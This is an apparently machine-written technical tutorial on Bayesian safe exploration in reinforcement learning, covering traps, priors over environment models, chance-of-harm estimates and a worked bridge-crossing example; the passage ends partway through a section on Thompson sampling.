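# Estimating the harm of exploratory actions from a Bayesian prior over environment models

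## Why exploration can do lasting damage

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. Nobody tells the agent which action is right, so it has to try some whose results it does not know. An action is exploratory if the agent takes it at least partly to learn from the result. Most exploratory actions do little harm, but a few wreck a robot the agent controls or trap the agent permanently. The agent has to choose an action before it knows whether it is one of these.

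Safe exploration is the study of how to learn when exploring can do lasting damage. In the Bayesian approach, the agent starts with a probability distribution over models of how its environment responds. Before acting, it uses that distribution to compute how likely an action is to lead to lasting low reward. It rejects the action if the probability is too high, but still explores where the payoff may be large.

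### Agents, models and beliefs

The usual description of an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the current state alone, however the agent got there. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent's goal, in the textbook account that Murphy gives in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. If the process never ends, that sum can be infinite, so later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the discounted return is

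r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and the value of a state under a policy is the expected return from starting there and following that policy, as Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues define it in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015). If no reward exceeds R, no value exceeds R/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 that ceiling is 10R, and a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now.

An agent that knew all the transition probabilities could work out the best policy without trying anything. Exploration comes in because it does not know them. A transition model is one complete hypothesis about them: it gives the probability of each next state after each action in each state. Before it has any data, a Bayesian agent gives every transition model m a probability P(m), its prior. After data D, the new probability, the posterior, follows from Bayes' rule:

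P(m | D) = P(D | m) P(m) / Σₘ′ P(D | m′) P(m′)

A model gains weight if it made the data more probable than its rivals did on average. The agent's belief is its current distribution over models, which is the prior at the start and the latest posterior after that. Data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which model is true, but not the randomness inside a model, like that of a fair coin.

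### Exploring where every mistake is forgivable

In the simplest exploration method, ε-greedy, the agent usually takes the action that looks best but takes a random one with a small probability ε. Other methods add a bonus to the estimated value of actions that the agent has seldom tried. *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives a standard form of the bonus: a constant divided by the square root of the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state. R-max, an older algorithm, adds the largest reward available in the environment to every transition that the agent does not yet know well.

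Many such methods come with proofs that the agent will eventually do well. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) points out that these proofs tend to rely on the environment being ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. Informally, this means the agent can eventually recover from any mistake.

If an agent can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average by the quickest route, a bad experiment loses it roughly D steps' worth of reward while it makes its way back. A finite environment has only so many things to try, so over a long enough run the reward lost to all the experiments shrinks to almost nothing per step. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (Boone, 2025) presents an algorithm whose regret, the total shortfall against the best policy,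 grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Boone, like others who work on regret, calls an environment of this kind "communicating" and reserves "ergodic" for a stronger property, that the agent keeps returning to every state whatever policy it follows. Whether mistakes can be permanent depends on the weaker property.

Liaw and Plaut note in *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) that the same assumption appears in other forms. In some proofs, the agent returns to the start after each episode. In problems without states, a limit on how bad any reward can be is enough, because then no single choice can do more than a fixed amount of harm.

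### What a trap does

A trap is a set of low-reward states that no policy can leave. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, describes nearly the smallest environment that contains one. The agent starts in state s₁. Action a keeps it there and gives a reward of 1 per step. Action b moves it to s₂, where its reward is 0 forever, whatever it does.

In this environment, an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 randomly takes action *b* in 5% of steps, even after it has settled on *a* as the better action. The chance that it is still in s₁ after 100 steps is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. An exploration bonus also leads the agent to *b*. Each use of *a* shrinks the bonus on *a*, while the untried *b* keeps its full bonus, so *b* eventually looks better. Taking *b* once is enough to cause the lasting damage. Kosoy remarks that algorithms with a random exploration phase eventually enter every trap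 they encounter.

Physical machines can get into many states that they cannot leave. Moldovan and Abbeel give the example of a robot helicopter learning to fly, which cannot recover on its own after a crash and so can no longer use what it has learned. They complain that authors present ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption when it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. They also simulated a rover on a stretch of Martian terrain that could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5, so it could enter a steep crater and be unable to get out. An explorer with no safety constraint soon got stuck in a crater and ended up knowing less about the terrain than explorers restricted to routes with a probable way back. This result comes from one simulated area, but the reason for it is general, since a trapped agent can no longer explore.

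Some standards of success hide the damage. One of them asks only that the agent eventually act as well as possible from wherever it has got to. An agent in a trap passes, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), since the best policy from inside the trap does just as badly. (They also proved that agents which explore enough to meet this standard in every computable environment end up destroyed or incapacitated, given an assumption about the true environment.)

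Exploration can do lasting damage even when there is no state the agent can get stuck in. Liaw and Plaut study an agent that can abstain, for a reward of 0, or act, for a reward that is at most 1 but has no lower limit. If the situations it meets can be unusual enough, then under some reward functions an agent that always acts in the first round has infinite expected regret, which no amount of later success can offset.

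### The safe exploration problem

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed safe exploration among five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. Their recurring example is an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. They observed that the exploration methods ε-greedy and R-max include nothing to avoid dangerous situations. They thought more sophisticated methods might do greater harm, because following a coherent bad plan for many steps can be worse than taking random actions.

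Engineers often hand-code safeguards against dangerous exploration. For example, they can program a helicopter to override its policy and climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues grant that this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance, but they doubt that anyone could list everything that could go wrong for an agent running a power grid.

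Ten years later, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee et al., 2026) still calls safe exploration a fundamental challenge. It also counts every action as exploratory to some degree, whatever its purpose, when the agent is uncertain how the environment responds, because the action's consequences are then uncertain too.

Exploration can also do lasting damage outside robotics. *R-WoM* (2025), a paper on agents that operate a computer for a user, advises against naive trial and error because many actions on a real machine are irreversible or hard to undo. Its agent instead simulates each candidate action a few steps ahead in a model before choosing one.

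### Learning about an action without taking it

When an agent first encounters a possible trap, its model of the environment can only come from prior knowledge. If we swap a and b in Kosoy's environment, the new version looks identical to the original from s₁, so an algorithm without prior knowledge must do badly in at least one of them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls a similar case the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. Caution doesn't help, because there is no cautious option and nothing to observe before the choice.

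Vignola and colleagues state that no one can certify any policy as safe without structural assumptions about the environment. Their method starts from a class of models broad enough to include the true model and narrow enough that at least one policy is safe under all of them. Kosoy considers this prior knowledge a modest requirement, because people already have it for any task a person can do. In Kosoy's view, the hard part is getting it into the machine.

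Amodei and colleagues give a homely example of what such knowledge buys. Someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or buy a book about tigers, and it takes very little prior knowledge to see which is safer. The book is useful because what is printed in it has some connection with what tigers do. A Bayesian agent needs a connection of the same kind, and the mathematics shows where it has to sit. The agent's prediction for an action a that it has never taken is an average over its models:

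P(s′ | s, a, D) = Σₘ P(s′ | s, a, m) P(m | D)

All the data D come from actions other than a. They can change this prediction only by changing the weights P(m | D), and only if the models that gain weight predict different outcomes for a than the models that lose weight.

Suppose the prior treats the results of actions a and b as independent. Data on b then give more weight to the models that predicted b correctly, but the predictions about a have the same distribution among those models as in the whole prior. The agent's prediction for a therefore doesn't change, and the agent can find out whether a leads to a trap only by taking it. If the prior links the two actions, evidence about b is also evidence about a.

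The central idea of the Bayesian approach is that structure in the prior lets an agent learn about an action without taking it. Moldovan and Abbeel note that researchers usually assume independence because it makes the computation easier, and they argue that an agent's ability to learn about actions before trying them is critical for safety. They give the example of a novice helicopter pilot, who lifts the machine barely off the ground and puts it down again several times, then tries out the controls while still low enough to land safely by switching everything off. The same mechanics govern the helicopter at one metre and at fifty, so the pilot can learn part of how to fly high while still at a height where a mistake does little harm.

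The links have to be real, because a prior that connects two unrelated things will make the agent confident about an action it knows nothing about.

### The crossing example

A small numerical example lets us compare ways of handling this risk. An agent at a bridge can stay where it is, cross, or inspect the bridge once before choosing. It has two transition models that differ only about the bridge. In one, the bridge is sound and the agent could walk back over it, though it would have no reason to, while in the other the bridge is a trap.

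| Action | If the bridge is sound | If the bridge is a trap |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.5 a step | 0.5 a step |
| Cross | 1 a step for ever | 0 a step for ever |
| Inspect (once only) | 0 for that step; the report is "sound" with probability 0.9 | 0 for that step; the report is "trap" with probability 0.9 |

The prior chance of a trap is 0.3, and the discount factor is 0.9. After inspecting, the agent may stay or cross, as before.

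With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of r at every step for ever has a discounted return of r/(1 − 0.9) = 10r. Multiplying all values by 1 − 0.9, as Kosoy also does, turns this back into r and keeps every value between 0 and 1. Staying for ever is then worth 0.5, a sound bridge is worth 1, and a trap is worth 0.

Unlike the agent in the Heaven or Hell problem, this agent has a safe option and can gather evidence without stepping onto the bridge. It learns nothing about the bridge by staying where it is, so after a thousand steps with a reward of 0.5 the chance of a trap is still 0.3. Inspecting the bridge is informative because the prior links the report to the bridge's state. However, one trap in ten is reported as "sound", and the agent cannot tell that report from a true one until it has crossed.

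## Writing the prior and computing the chance of harm

The agent at the bridge has only two transition models, and its designer gave one of them a probability of 0.3. Most priors are harder to write. In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, a transition model specifies the probability of every next state for each of 400 state-action pairs, and the prior is a distribution over all such models. Designers usually define this distribution with counts, hidden causes that several actions share, or an explicit list of hypotheses.

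### Independent counts

The commonest prior treats each state-action pair as a separate die of unknown bias. It gives each pair a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to 1. The designer picks a positive number α(s, a, s′) for every possible next state s′, and these numbers act like transitions that the agent has already seen. If the agent then observes the transition N(s, a, s′) times, the posterior is another Dirichlet distribution, and the update is plain addition:

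α(s, a, s′) → α(s, a, s′) + N(s, a, s′)

The predicted probability of s′ is its updated count divided by the sum of the updated counts for all next states. Dearden, Friedman and Andre (1999), in *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, used such counts to maintain a distribution over MDPs, using about the same computational resources as a single estimate. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most existing work on Bayesian reinforcement learning uses Dirichlet distributions. A designer who knows nothing in advance commonly sets α = 1 for every next state, as in *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026).

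Under this default, the estimated chance of harm depends on how many states the designer lists. An untried action has a probability of 1/K of leading to each of K listed states. If one of them is a trap, the chance of landing in it is 20% when the designer lists five possible next states and 0.1% when the designer lists a thousand, even though the designer knows no more about the action in one case than in the other. A long list also slows learning. With a thousand states, ten identical transitions raise the predicted probability of an eleventh to only 11/1010, or about 1%. Dearden and colleagues suggest sparse priors, which assume that an action can lead to only a few of the listed states and reserve a little probability for new ones.

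For safety, the greater weakness is that each pair has its own counts. Dearden and colleagues proved that if a prior treats the pairs as independent, every later posterior does too, so the agent learns about an action only by taking it. They tested their agents in a small maze where one square carried a 10-point penalty, and the agents stopped exploring that square after a few visits. The agents only lost points on those visits, but they could not have continued after a first visit to a real trap.

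### Shared causes

Suppose a rover must decide whether to drive down a steep slope. The soil is either firm or loose, with a probability of 0.5 each, and it is the same everywhere.

| Soil | Chance of slipping on a gentle slope | Chance of getting stuck on the steep slope |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Loose | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Before the rover drives, its chance of getting stuck on the steep slope is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.31. It then makes five drives on gentle slopes, where slipping does no harm. The probability of five drives without a slip is 0.9⁵ = 0.59 on firm soil and 0.5⁵ = 0.03 on loose soil. If the wheels never slip, the probability of loose soil and the chance of getting stuck on the steep slope therefore both fall to about 0.05. If the wheels slip on three of the five drives, the chance of getting stuck rises to 0.59.

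A rover with independent Dirichlet priors can start from the same 0.31 chance of getting stuck on the steep slope, with a count of 3.1 for "stuck" and 6.9 for "not stuck". That estimate stays the same after five or even five thousand drives on gentle slopes without getting stuck.

In the grid worlds that Moldovan and Abbeel simulated, the hidden causes are heights. Each square has an unknown height from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and the agent can step down any distance but up only one level. The heights are independent, but the outcomes of different moves are not, because every move into or out of a square depends on that square's height. In one case, the agent considers a step east, after which its way home would cross a square it has not yet seen. One of the five possible heights would block that route, so the agent can calculate before moving that its chance of getting home is 0.8.

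Shared causes make the computation harder, since the agent can no longer update each state-action pair on its own.

### Lists of hypotheses

A designer who can name the possibilities can list them and give each a weight. The list in the crossing example has two entries. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, tested a longer one. Their agent chooses among ten actions, each with ten known yes-or-no features. Ten hidden yes-or-no values determine which features add to the reward, and an action's average reward is the number of those features it has. The hidden values have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, all equally likely at the start. Observing one reward changes the weights of all the combinations, so the agent learns something about the nine actions it did not take.

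A list of hypotheses can also be infinite, as long as the weights add up to no more than 1, as ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on do. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) use such a list in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Its models may depend on the whole history as well as the current state, and the proofs assume that the true environment is on the list. The best-known agent with such a prior is AIXI, a theoretical ideal that no computer can run exactly. It maximises expected reward under a prior that covers every computable environment and favours simple ones. Ebtekar and Cohen note that AIXI may avoid traps or be steered into them, depending on its prior. Including every computable hypothesis is therefore not enough to make an agent safe, because its behaviour also depends on how much weight the dangerous hypotheses get.

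### Sources of prior knowledge

Physics often guarantees that similar actions from similar states have similar results. Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, turn this into a bound. If the agent has seen where one action leads, then another action from another state must lead to within

L_s × (distance between the states) + L_a × (distance between the actions)

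of the same place. Say that L_s is 1, L_a is 2, and a robot driving at speed 1.0 ended up at the 5-metre mark. If it starts 0.1 metres away and drives at speed 1.1, it must end up within 0.3 metres of that mark. The robot may try this if it already knows that everything in that range is safe. Each further observation gives another range, and the result must lie where all the ranges overlap. In Bayesian terms, the bound gives zero weight to every model that breaks it. (Gaussian processes replace the hard bound with probabilities.) The designer has to estimate L_s and L_a beforehand. Values that are too large only slow the exploration down, but values that are too small would let the robot take unsafe actions in the belief that they were safe.

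The prior can also come from a map. For their Mars rover, Moldovan and Abbeel used a terrain model made from orbit, with one height per metre and an accuracy of about a quarter of a metre. They smoothed it to get the expected height of each 20-metre square. For the variance, they added the local roughness to the measurement error, so the prior is less certain on rough ground than on smooth ground. The rover can climb slopes of up to 5 degrees, which is a rise of 1.75 metres over 20 metres. Suppose the map shows a square 1.25 metres below the rover, and the ground is so smooth that only measurement error matters. The difference in height then has a standard deviation of 0.35 metres, and the chance that the rover could not climb back out is about 8%.

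Putting probabilities on a simulator's adjustable settings turns it into a prior. In *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) describe a drone that must carry a load across a valley. The wind pushes it off course with a probability that depends on the weather, and historical records supply the probability of each kind of weather. Each draw from the records fixes all the transition probabilities together. They call it unrealistic to treat the weather as independent from one state of the drone to the next, and warn that this can make the results too pessimistic.

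Knowledge can also come from earlier tasks. Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, consider tasks that have the same transition probabilities and differ only in their rewards. For example, a robot may have to reach different places in one building, and bumping into a wall is bad wherever it is going. For each action in each state, they measure how far its value falls short of the best action's in each earlier task, as a fraction of the best action's value. They then multiply the average shortfall by a measure of how consistent it is across tasks. With three earlier tasks, an action that falls short by 0.85 in all of them scores 0.85, and one that falls short by 0.9 in one task and by nothing in the others scores about 0.27. Actions with high scores get a penalty, and in a new task the agent usually rejects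 an exploratory action whose penalised value is below average.

This gives the agent a ranking of actions but no probability of harm, and Karimpanal and colleagues stress that its usefulness depends heavily on how correct the ranking is. If the transition probabilities are the same across tasks, a Bayesian agent can simply use its posterior from one task as its prior for the next. With Dirichlet priors, that means keeping the counts, though an action that nobody tried in the earlier tasks still has no observations.

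### Defining the chance of harm

Once the agent has a belief, it can ask how likely an action is to end badly. Let G be the discounted return after the agent takes action a and then follows a plan π, and let c be the lowest return that its designer will accept. The chance of harm is

H(a, π) = Σₘ P(m | D) × P(G < c | m, a, π)

The second factor is the probability of a bad return under each model, and the sum averages this probability over the models. Bengio and colleagues use the same kind of average for any harm that either happens or does not. In an MDP, they multiply the model's probability of each next state by the probability that the state is harmful. The probability that a state is harmful can come from a separate specification of harm, so the agent's data need not include past disasters. In the test with ten actions, one of their safeguards refuses any action whose averaged chance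 of harm is above a limit C.

Even a strict-looking limit on the risk of each step can allow a high total risk over a whole run. Bengio and colleagues point out that if every step carries a risk of 0.1, the chance of disaster within 25 steps is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 0.93. In their experiments with C = 0.1, disaster often occurred even under a safeguard that knew the true model. To keep the total below 0.1 over 25 steps, each step's risk would have to stay below about 0.004. This calculation assumes that the risks are independent. When all the steps depend on the same unknown fact, such as the soil, each success makes the next step look safer, and the total risk is lower. Computing H for the whole plan accounts for this dependence.

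The right limit also depends on the prior. In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) simulated an agent crossing a slippery bridge on a grid. Each move has a 96% chance of going as intended and a 1% chance of going wrong in each of four ways. The agent may take only actions whose estimated risk is below a limit, or the action with the lowest estimate if there are none. The table gives averages over ten agents. The first column shows the Dirichlet count for the intended result and for each of the others.

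| Prior counts | Risk limit | Episodes | Successful crossings | Entries into unsafe squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.33 | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.01 | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 |
| 12 and 1 | 0.01 | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 |
| 96 and 1 | 0.01 | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 |
| 96 and 1 | 0.0033 | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 |

With the uniform prior, the agent entered unsafe squares more often under the stricter limit, in 28% of episodes instead of 11%. Next to an unsafe square, this prior gives every untried action a 20% chance of leading into it, so no action passes a limit of 1%. The agent then takes the action with the lowest estimated chance of harm, and since all the estimates start out equal, its first choice is random. If that action causes no harm, the agent repeats it on every later visit. In one run it chose to stay where it was, and from then on, each time it reached that square, it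 stayed until it slipped off.

The prior with counts of 96 and 1 gets the slipping probabilities exactly right, but at the same limit it led to more accidents than the cruder prior with counts of 12 and 1. The cruder prior sets the chance of each slip at 6.25% instead of 1%, which kept the agent a square further from danger. The agent with the accurate prior needed a limit a third as high to be nearly as safe.

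The agent must also decide how far ahead to look. Mitta and colleagues used two steps on the bridge because their agent could see only two squares away. That is enough to avoid falling off an edge but not to notice a valley that narrows into a dead end. A very long horizon, however, can make the agent slow to gain confidence. Ebtekar and Cohen explain that under AIXI's kind of prior, confidence that no future reward will ever be negative can grow more slowly than any computable function, while confidence about the near future typically becomes high much earlier. Discounting offers a natural cutoff, since with γ = 0.9, rewards after the first 44 steps make up less than 1% of the largest possible return.

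The chance of harm also depends on what the agent does after the action. This could make the calculation circular, because the agent will choose its later actions partly by their estimated risk. Mitta and colleagues avoid this circularity by assuming that the agent will always choose the action that looks safest from then on. The estimate therefore describes the best case, and an agent that goes back to pursuing reward after its first step runs a higher risk than it computed.

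The agent must also be able to carry out the later plan without knowing which model is true. When Badings and colleagues report an 80% success probability for the drone, they mean that some successful strategy exists in 80% of weather conditions. That measure suits a drone whose operators can see the weather before takeoff, but not an agent that has to act without knowing the true model. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a case where the way home goes through one place in half the models and a different place in the other half. A way home exists in every model, but if the agent can't reverse a wrong choice, its chance of getting home is 0.5.

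### Estimating the chance by sampling

The sum over models is usually too long to compute, but the agent can estimate it by simulation:

1. Draw one transition model from the posterior.
2. Simulate the action and the later plan in that model, up to the horizon.
3. Count a failure if the return is below c.
4. Repeat with a newly drawn model each time, and divide the failures by the number of runs.

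To draw from a Dirichlet posterior, a program takes each state-action pair and draws one number per next state from a gamma distribution whose shape is that state's count. It then divides each number by the total for that pair. If the plan depends on what the agent observes, the simulated agent also has to make observations and update its belief.

If the chance of harm is 1% or more, the probability of n runs without a failure is at most 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. So 299 runs without a failure put the chance of harm below 1% with 95% confidence. Badings and colleagues have a formula that gives the same number, log(1 − β)/log η rounded up, where β is the confidence and η is the share of draws that must pass. The number of runs required does not depend on the size of the environment or the number of unknown parameters. One failure raises it to 473. Putting the chance of harm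 below one in a million with the same confidence takes about three million runs without a failure.

An agent that repeats this at every step can reuse its sampled models. After each observation, Dearden and colleagues multiply each model's weight by the probability of that observation under the model, divided by the average prediction. When the total weight gets too low, they draw new models. Reweighting took about half the computing time of drawing new models at every step, but in their larger maze it did not find a good policy on every trial.

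All these draws come from the agent's own belief, so they can't show whether that belief is correct. If the designer of the crossing example had given the trap a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.3, the agent would get 299 clean runs in a row about 74% of the time, even if the bridge was a trap. With a prior of zero, it would get them every time. More simulation makes the estimate of H more precise, but only better prior knowledge or real observations can bring H closer to the truth.

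### Why averaging the models first misleads

Averaging the transition probabilities over all the models and then planning in the resulting single model can give a badly wrong answer over several steps, though it saves work and is correct for one step.

Suppose the agent is in a pit and may try to climb out ten times. In half of its models the wall is rough and climbing always works, and in the other half the wall is smooth and climbing never works. In the averaged model each try works with probability 0.5, so the chance of getting out is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 0.999. Under the agent's belief the chance is only 0.5, since more tries do not help on a smooth wall. The averaged model describes a wall that may switch between rough and smooth before every try, which none of the agent's models allow.

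The averaged model can also overestimate the chance of harm. If an action is always harmful in a tenth of the models and never harmful in the rest, taking it ten times causes harm with probability 0.1, but the averaged model gives 0.65.

Moldovan and Abbeel give a similar example with two models, in which a policy is unsafe under the belief but safe in the averaged model. They also tried the shortcut on their Mars rover, which did as badly as with no safety requirement even when they required a 98% chance of return, computed in the averaged model.

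The agent can still work with averages if it updates its belief after every imagined step, as in the correct calculation in *Bayesian Exploration Networks* (Fellows, Kaplowitz and colleagues, 2024). The first climb works with probability 0.5. If it fails, the imagined agent knows that the wall is smooth and gives the other nine tries no chance, so the total chance of success is 0.5.

Mitta and colleagues plan with average probabilities and present the result as an approximation, which is a good one in their case. When the prior treats state-action pairs as independent and the agent uses no pair twice, the average of a product of probabilities equals the product of their averages, and an agent has little room to repeat a pair within two steps. This equality can fail when the outcomes of different pairs depend on a shared cause. If the rover has to drive down two different steep slopes on the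 same soil, the averaged model puts its chance of getting through both at 0.69², or 0.48, while under its belief the chance is 0.5 × 0.98² + 0.5 × 0.4², or 0.56. The approximation is therefore least reliable for the priors that let an agent learn about untried actions.

### The chance of ruin at the bridge

In the crossing example, harm means a return below 0.25, where staying forever is worth 0.5 and a sound bridge is worth 1. Only entering the trap leads to a return that low, so if the agent crosses at once, its chance of harm is the prior probability of a trap, 0.30.

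If it inspects first, it can get the report "sound" in two ways. The bridge is sound and the report is right with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the bridge is a trap and the report is wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a trap after a report of "sound" is

0.03 / (0.63 + 0.03) ≈ 0.045

After a report of "trap" it is 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79.

Before it inspects, the agent can also work out the chance of harm for the whole plan "inspect, then cross only if the report is 'sound'". The plan causes harm only if the bridge is a trap and the report is wrong, so the chance is 0.03. This is lower than the 0.045 chance of harm from crossing after a "sound" report because it also counts the 34% of cases in which the report is "trap" and the agent stays where it is. The risk of a plan that begins with inspecting depends on what the agent does next. The chance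 of harm is 0.30 if the agent crosses regardless of the report and zero if it always stays.

A fixed limit between 0.03 and 0.045 can lead the agent to make inconsistent decisions. With a limit of 0.04, the agent would approve the plan, inspect the bridge, receive a favorable report, and then refuse to cross.

The chance of harm also depends on how the designer defines harm. An agent that inspects gives up one step of reward, so if it then stays, its return is 0.45. If the designer had set the lowest acceptable return at 0.48, this small loss would count as harm. The careful plan would then have a chance of harm of 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37, and crossing at once, still at 0.30, would look safer.

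## Weighing the risk of an exploratory action against what it may teach

An agent that wanted only to avoid harm would never cross the bridge, because even the careful plan of inspecting first and crossing only after a good report carries a 3% chance of harm. To decide whether that risk is worth taking, the agent also needs to know what it could gain by crossing and how much an inspection would improve its choice. It can account for all of this in one calculation if it treats its belief as part of its state.

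### The belief as part of the state

In a Bayes-adaptive MDP, each state pairs an ordinary state s with the agent's belief b. After an action a, the environment moves to a next state s′, and the agent updates b to a new belief b′ by Bayes' rule. The agent does not know the true probability of s′, so it uses P(s′ | s, a, b), the average of its models' predictions weighted by b. This larger process is fully known, so the agent can plan in it before acting. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) uses the history of past actions and states in place of b, which is equivalent because the prior and the history together determine the belief.

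The best achievable value satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value now in terms of the values one step later:

V(s, b) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′, b′) ]

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward. A policy that always takes the maximising action is Bayes-optimal. The equation has no separate term for curiosity or danger. If an observation could change the agent's next choice for the better, it raises the average value of the next step. A trap lowers the value of the action that leads to it, because V(s′, b′) is low there whatever the agent has learned. Fellows and colleagues conclude that a Bayesian agent faces no dilemma between exploring and exploiting. It takes the action with the highest value, which is sometimes exploratory.

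### Stay, cross or inspect

The calculation for the crossing example is short because the agent can inspect only once. The agent learns nothing by staying, so if staying is best now, it is always best, and its value is 0.50. The value of crossing is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70.

Inspecting earns nothing for one step, and the discount factor shrinks everything after that to 0.9 of its value. The report is "sound" with probability 0.66, and crossing is then worth 0.955. It is "trap" with probability 0.34. Crossing is then worth only 0.206, so the agent stays and gets 0.5. Altogether, inspecting is worth

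0.9 × (0.66 × 0.955 + 0.34 × 0.5) = 0.72

The Bayes-optimal agent therefore inspects. An agent that knew from the start whether the bridge was sound would average 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, which is 0.13 more than the best plan achieves without that knowledge.

For a general trap probability p, crossing is worth 1 − p, and inspecting and then following the report is worth

0.9 × [0.9(1 − p) + 0.5 × (0.1(1 − p) + 0.9p)] = 0.855 − 0.45p

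Crossing beats inspecting when p is below 0.145/0.55, or about 0.26. Inspecting beats staying when p is below 0.355/0.45, or about 0.79.

| Chance of a trap | Stay | Cross | Inspect first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.81 | Cross |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.7425 | Cross |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.72 | Inspect |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.585 | Inspect |
| 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.4725 | Stay |

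If the agent could not inspect, it would cross whenever p was below 0.5. The option to inspect makes it more careful when p is between 0.26 and 0.5, and more adventurous when p is between 0.5 and 0.79. A more patient agent inspects over a wider range because the lost step matters less to it. With a discount factor of 0.99, it inspects when p is between about 0.12 and 0.89.

### Accepting ruin for a better average

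When the chance of a trap is 25%, the Bayes-optimal agent crosses without inspecting first. Skipping the inspection raises its expected value by 0.0075 but also raises its chance of ruin from 2.5% to 25%. This choice follows from maximizing expected reward, which counts ruin only as a low return weighted by its probability. If the reward for staying were 0.05 per step instead of 0.5 and the agent could not inspect, it would cross even with a 94% chance of a trap.

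A designer who objects to this has to add something to the objective, such as a cap on the chance of harm. With a cap of 5%, the agent in the 25% case would have to inspect, which would lower its expected reward by only 0.0075. The designer could also give the trap a reward of −L per step instead of 0. With the original 0.3 chance of a trap, crossing at once is then worth 0.7 − 0.3L, and inspecting first is worth 0.72 − 0.027L. L would have to be above about 8.1 for the agent to refuse even the careful plan.

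A penalty trades harm against reward, so a large enough reward can still justify any risk, whereas a cap on harm rules out any action that exceeds it, however large the reward. The right penalty is also hard to choose. In *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) say that for methods that limit the expected penalty for harm, it is unclear how to set the penalties to get the desired caution.

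### When exploring stops being worth it

Exploring can also stop being worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent with two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Action A gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. Action B gives no reward until some unknown step, then a reward of 1 at every step from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to B never giving a reward. The probability that B's rewards start at step i is 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)), which is 1/4 for step 0, 1/12 for step 1, and keeps falling after that.

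An agent that always takes A gets 0.5. Suppose instead that it tries B once at step 0, and goes back to A for good if B pays nothing. It expects

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

so a Bayes-optimal agent has to explore early on. Now suppose that it tries B at step 100 and gets nothing. That rules out every starting time up to 100, and the probability that B never pays rises to 102/103. Another try is worth at most (102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1, or about 0.455. This is less than 0.5, so the agent is right to stop. The same arithmetic shows that a failure as early as step 9 is enough, since the remaining chance that B ever pays is then 1/12 and another try is worth at most 0.496.

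The agent may still be wrong about B. If B starts to give reward at step 200, the agent never finds out, and it loses half of the reward it could have had from then on. Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable to stop exploring, given what happens to agents that never stop. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He did not test it, although it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

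Action B is harmless apart from the lost reward, and the case for stopping is stronger when a failed try could be fatal. (With a gloomy enough prior, a Bayes-optimal agent never starts exploring at all.)

### Acting as if one drawn model were true

Thompson sampling, or posterior sampling, is a popular way to explore that takes much less computation. The agent draws one model from its belief, works out the best policy for that model and follows it for a while. Then it updates its belief and draws again.

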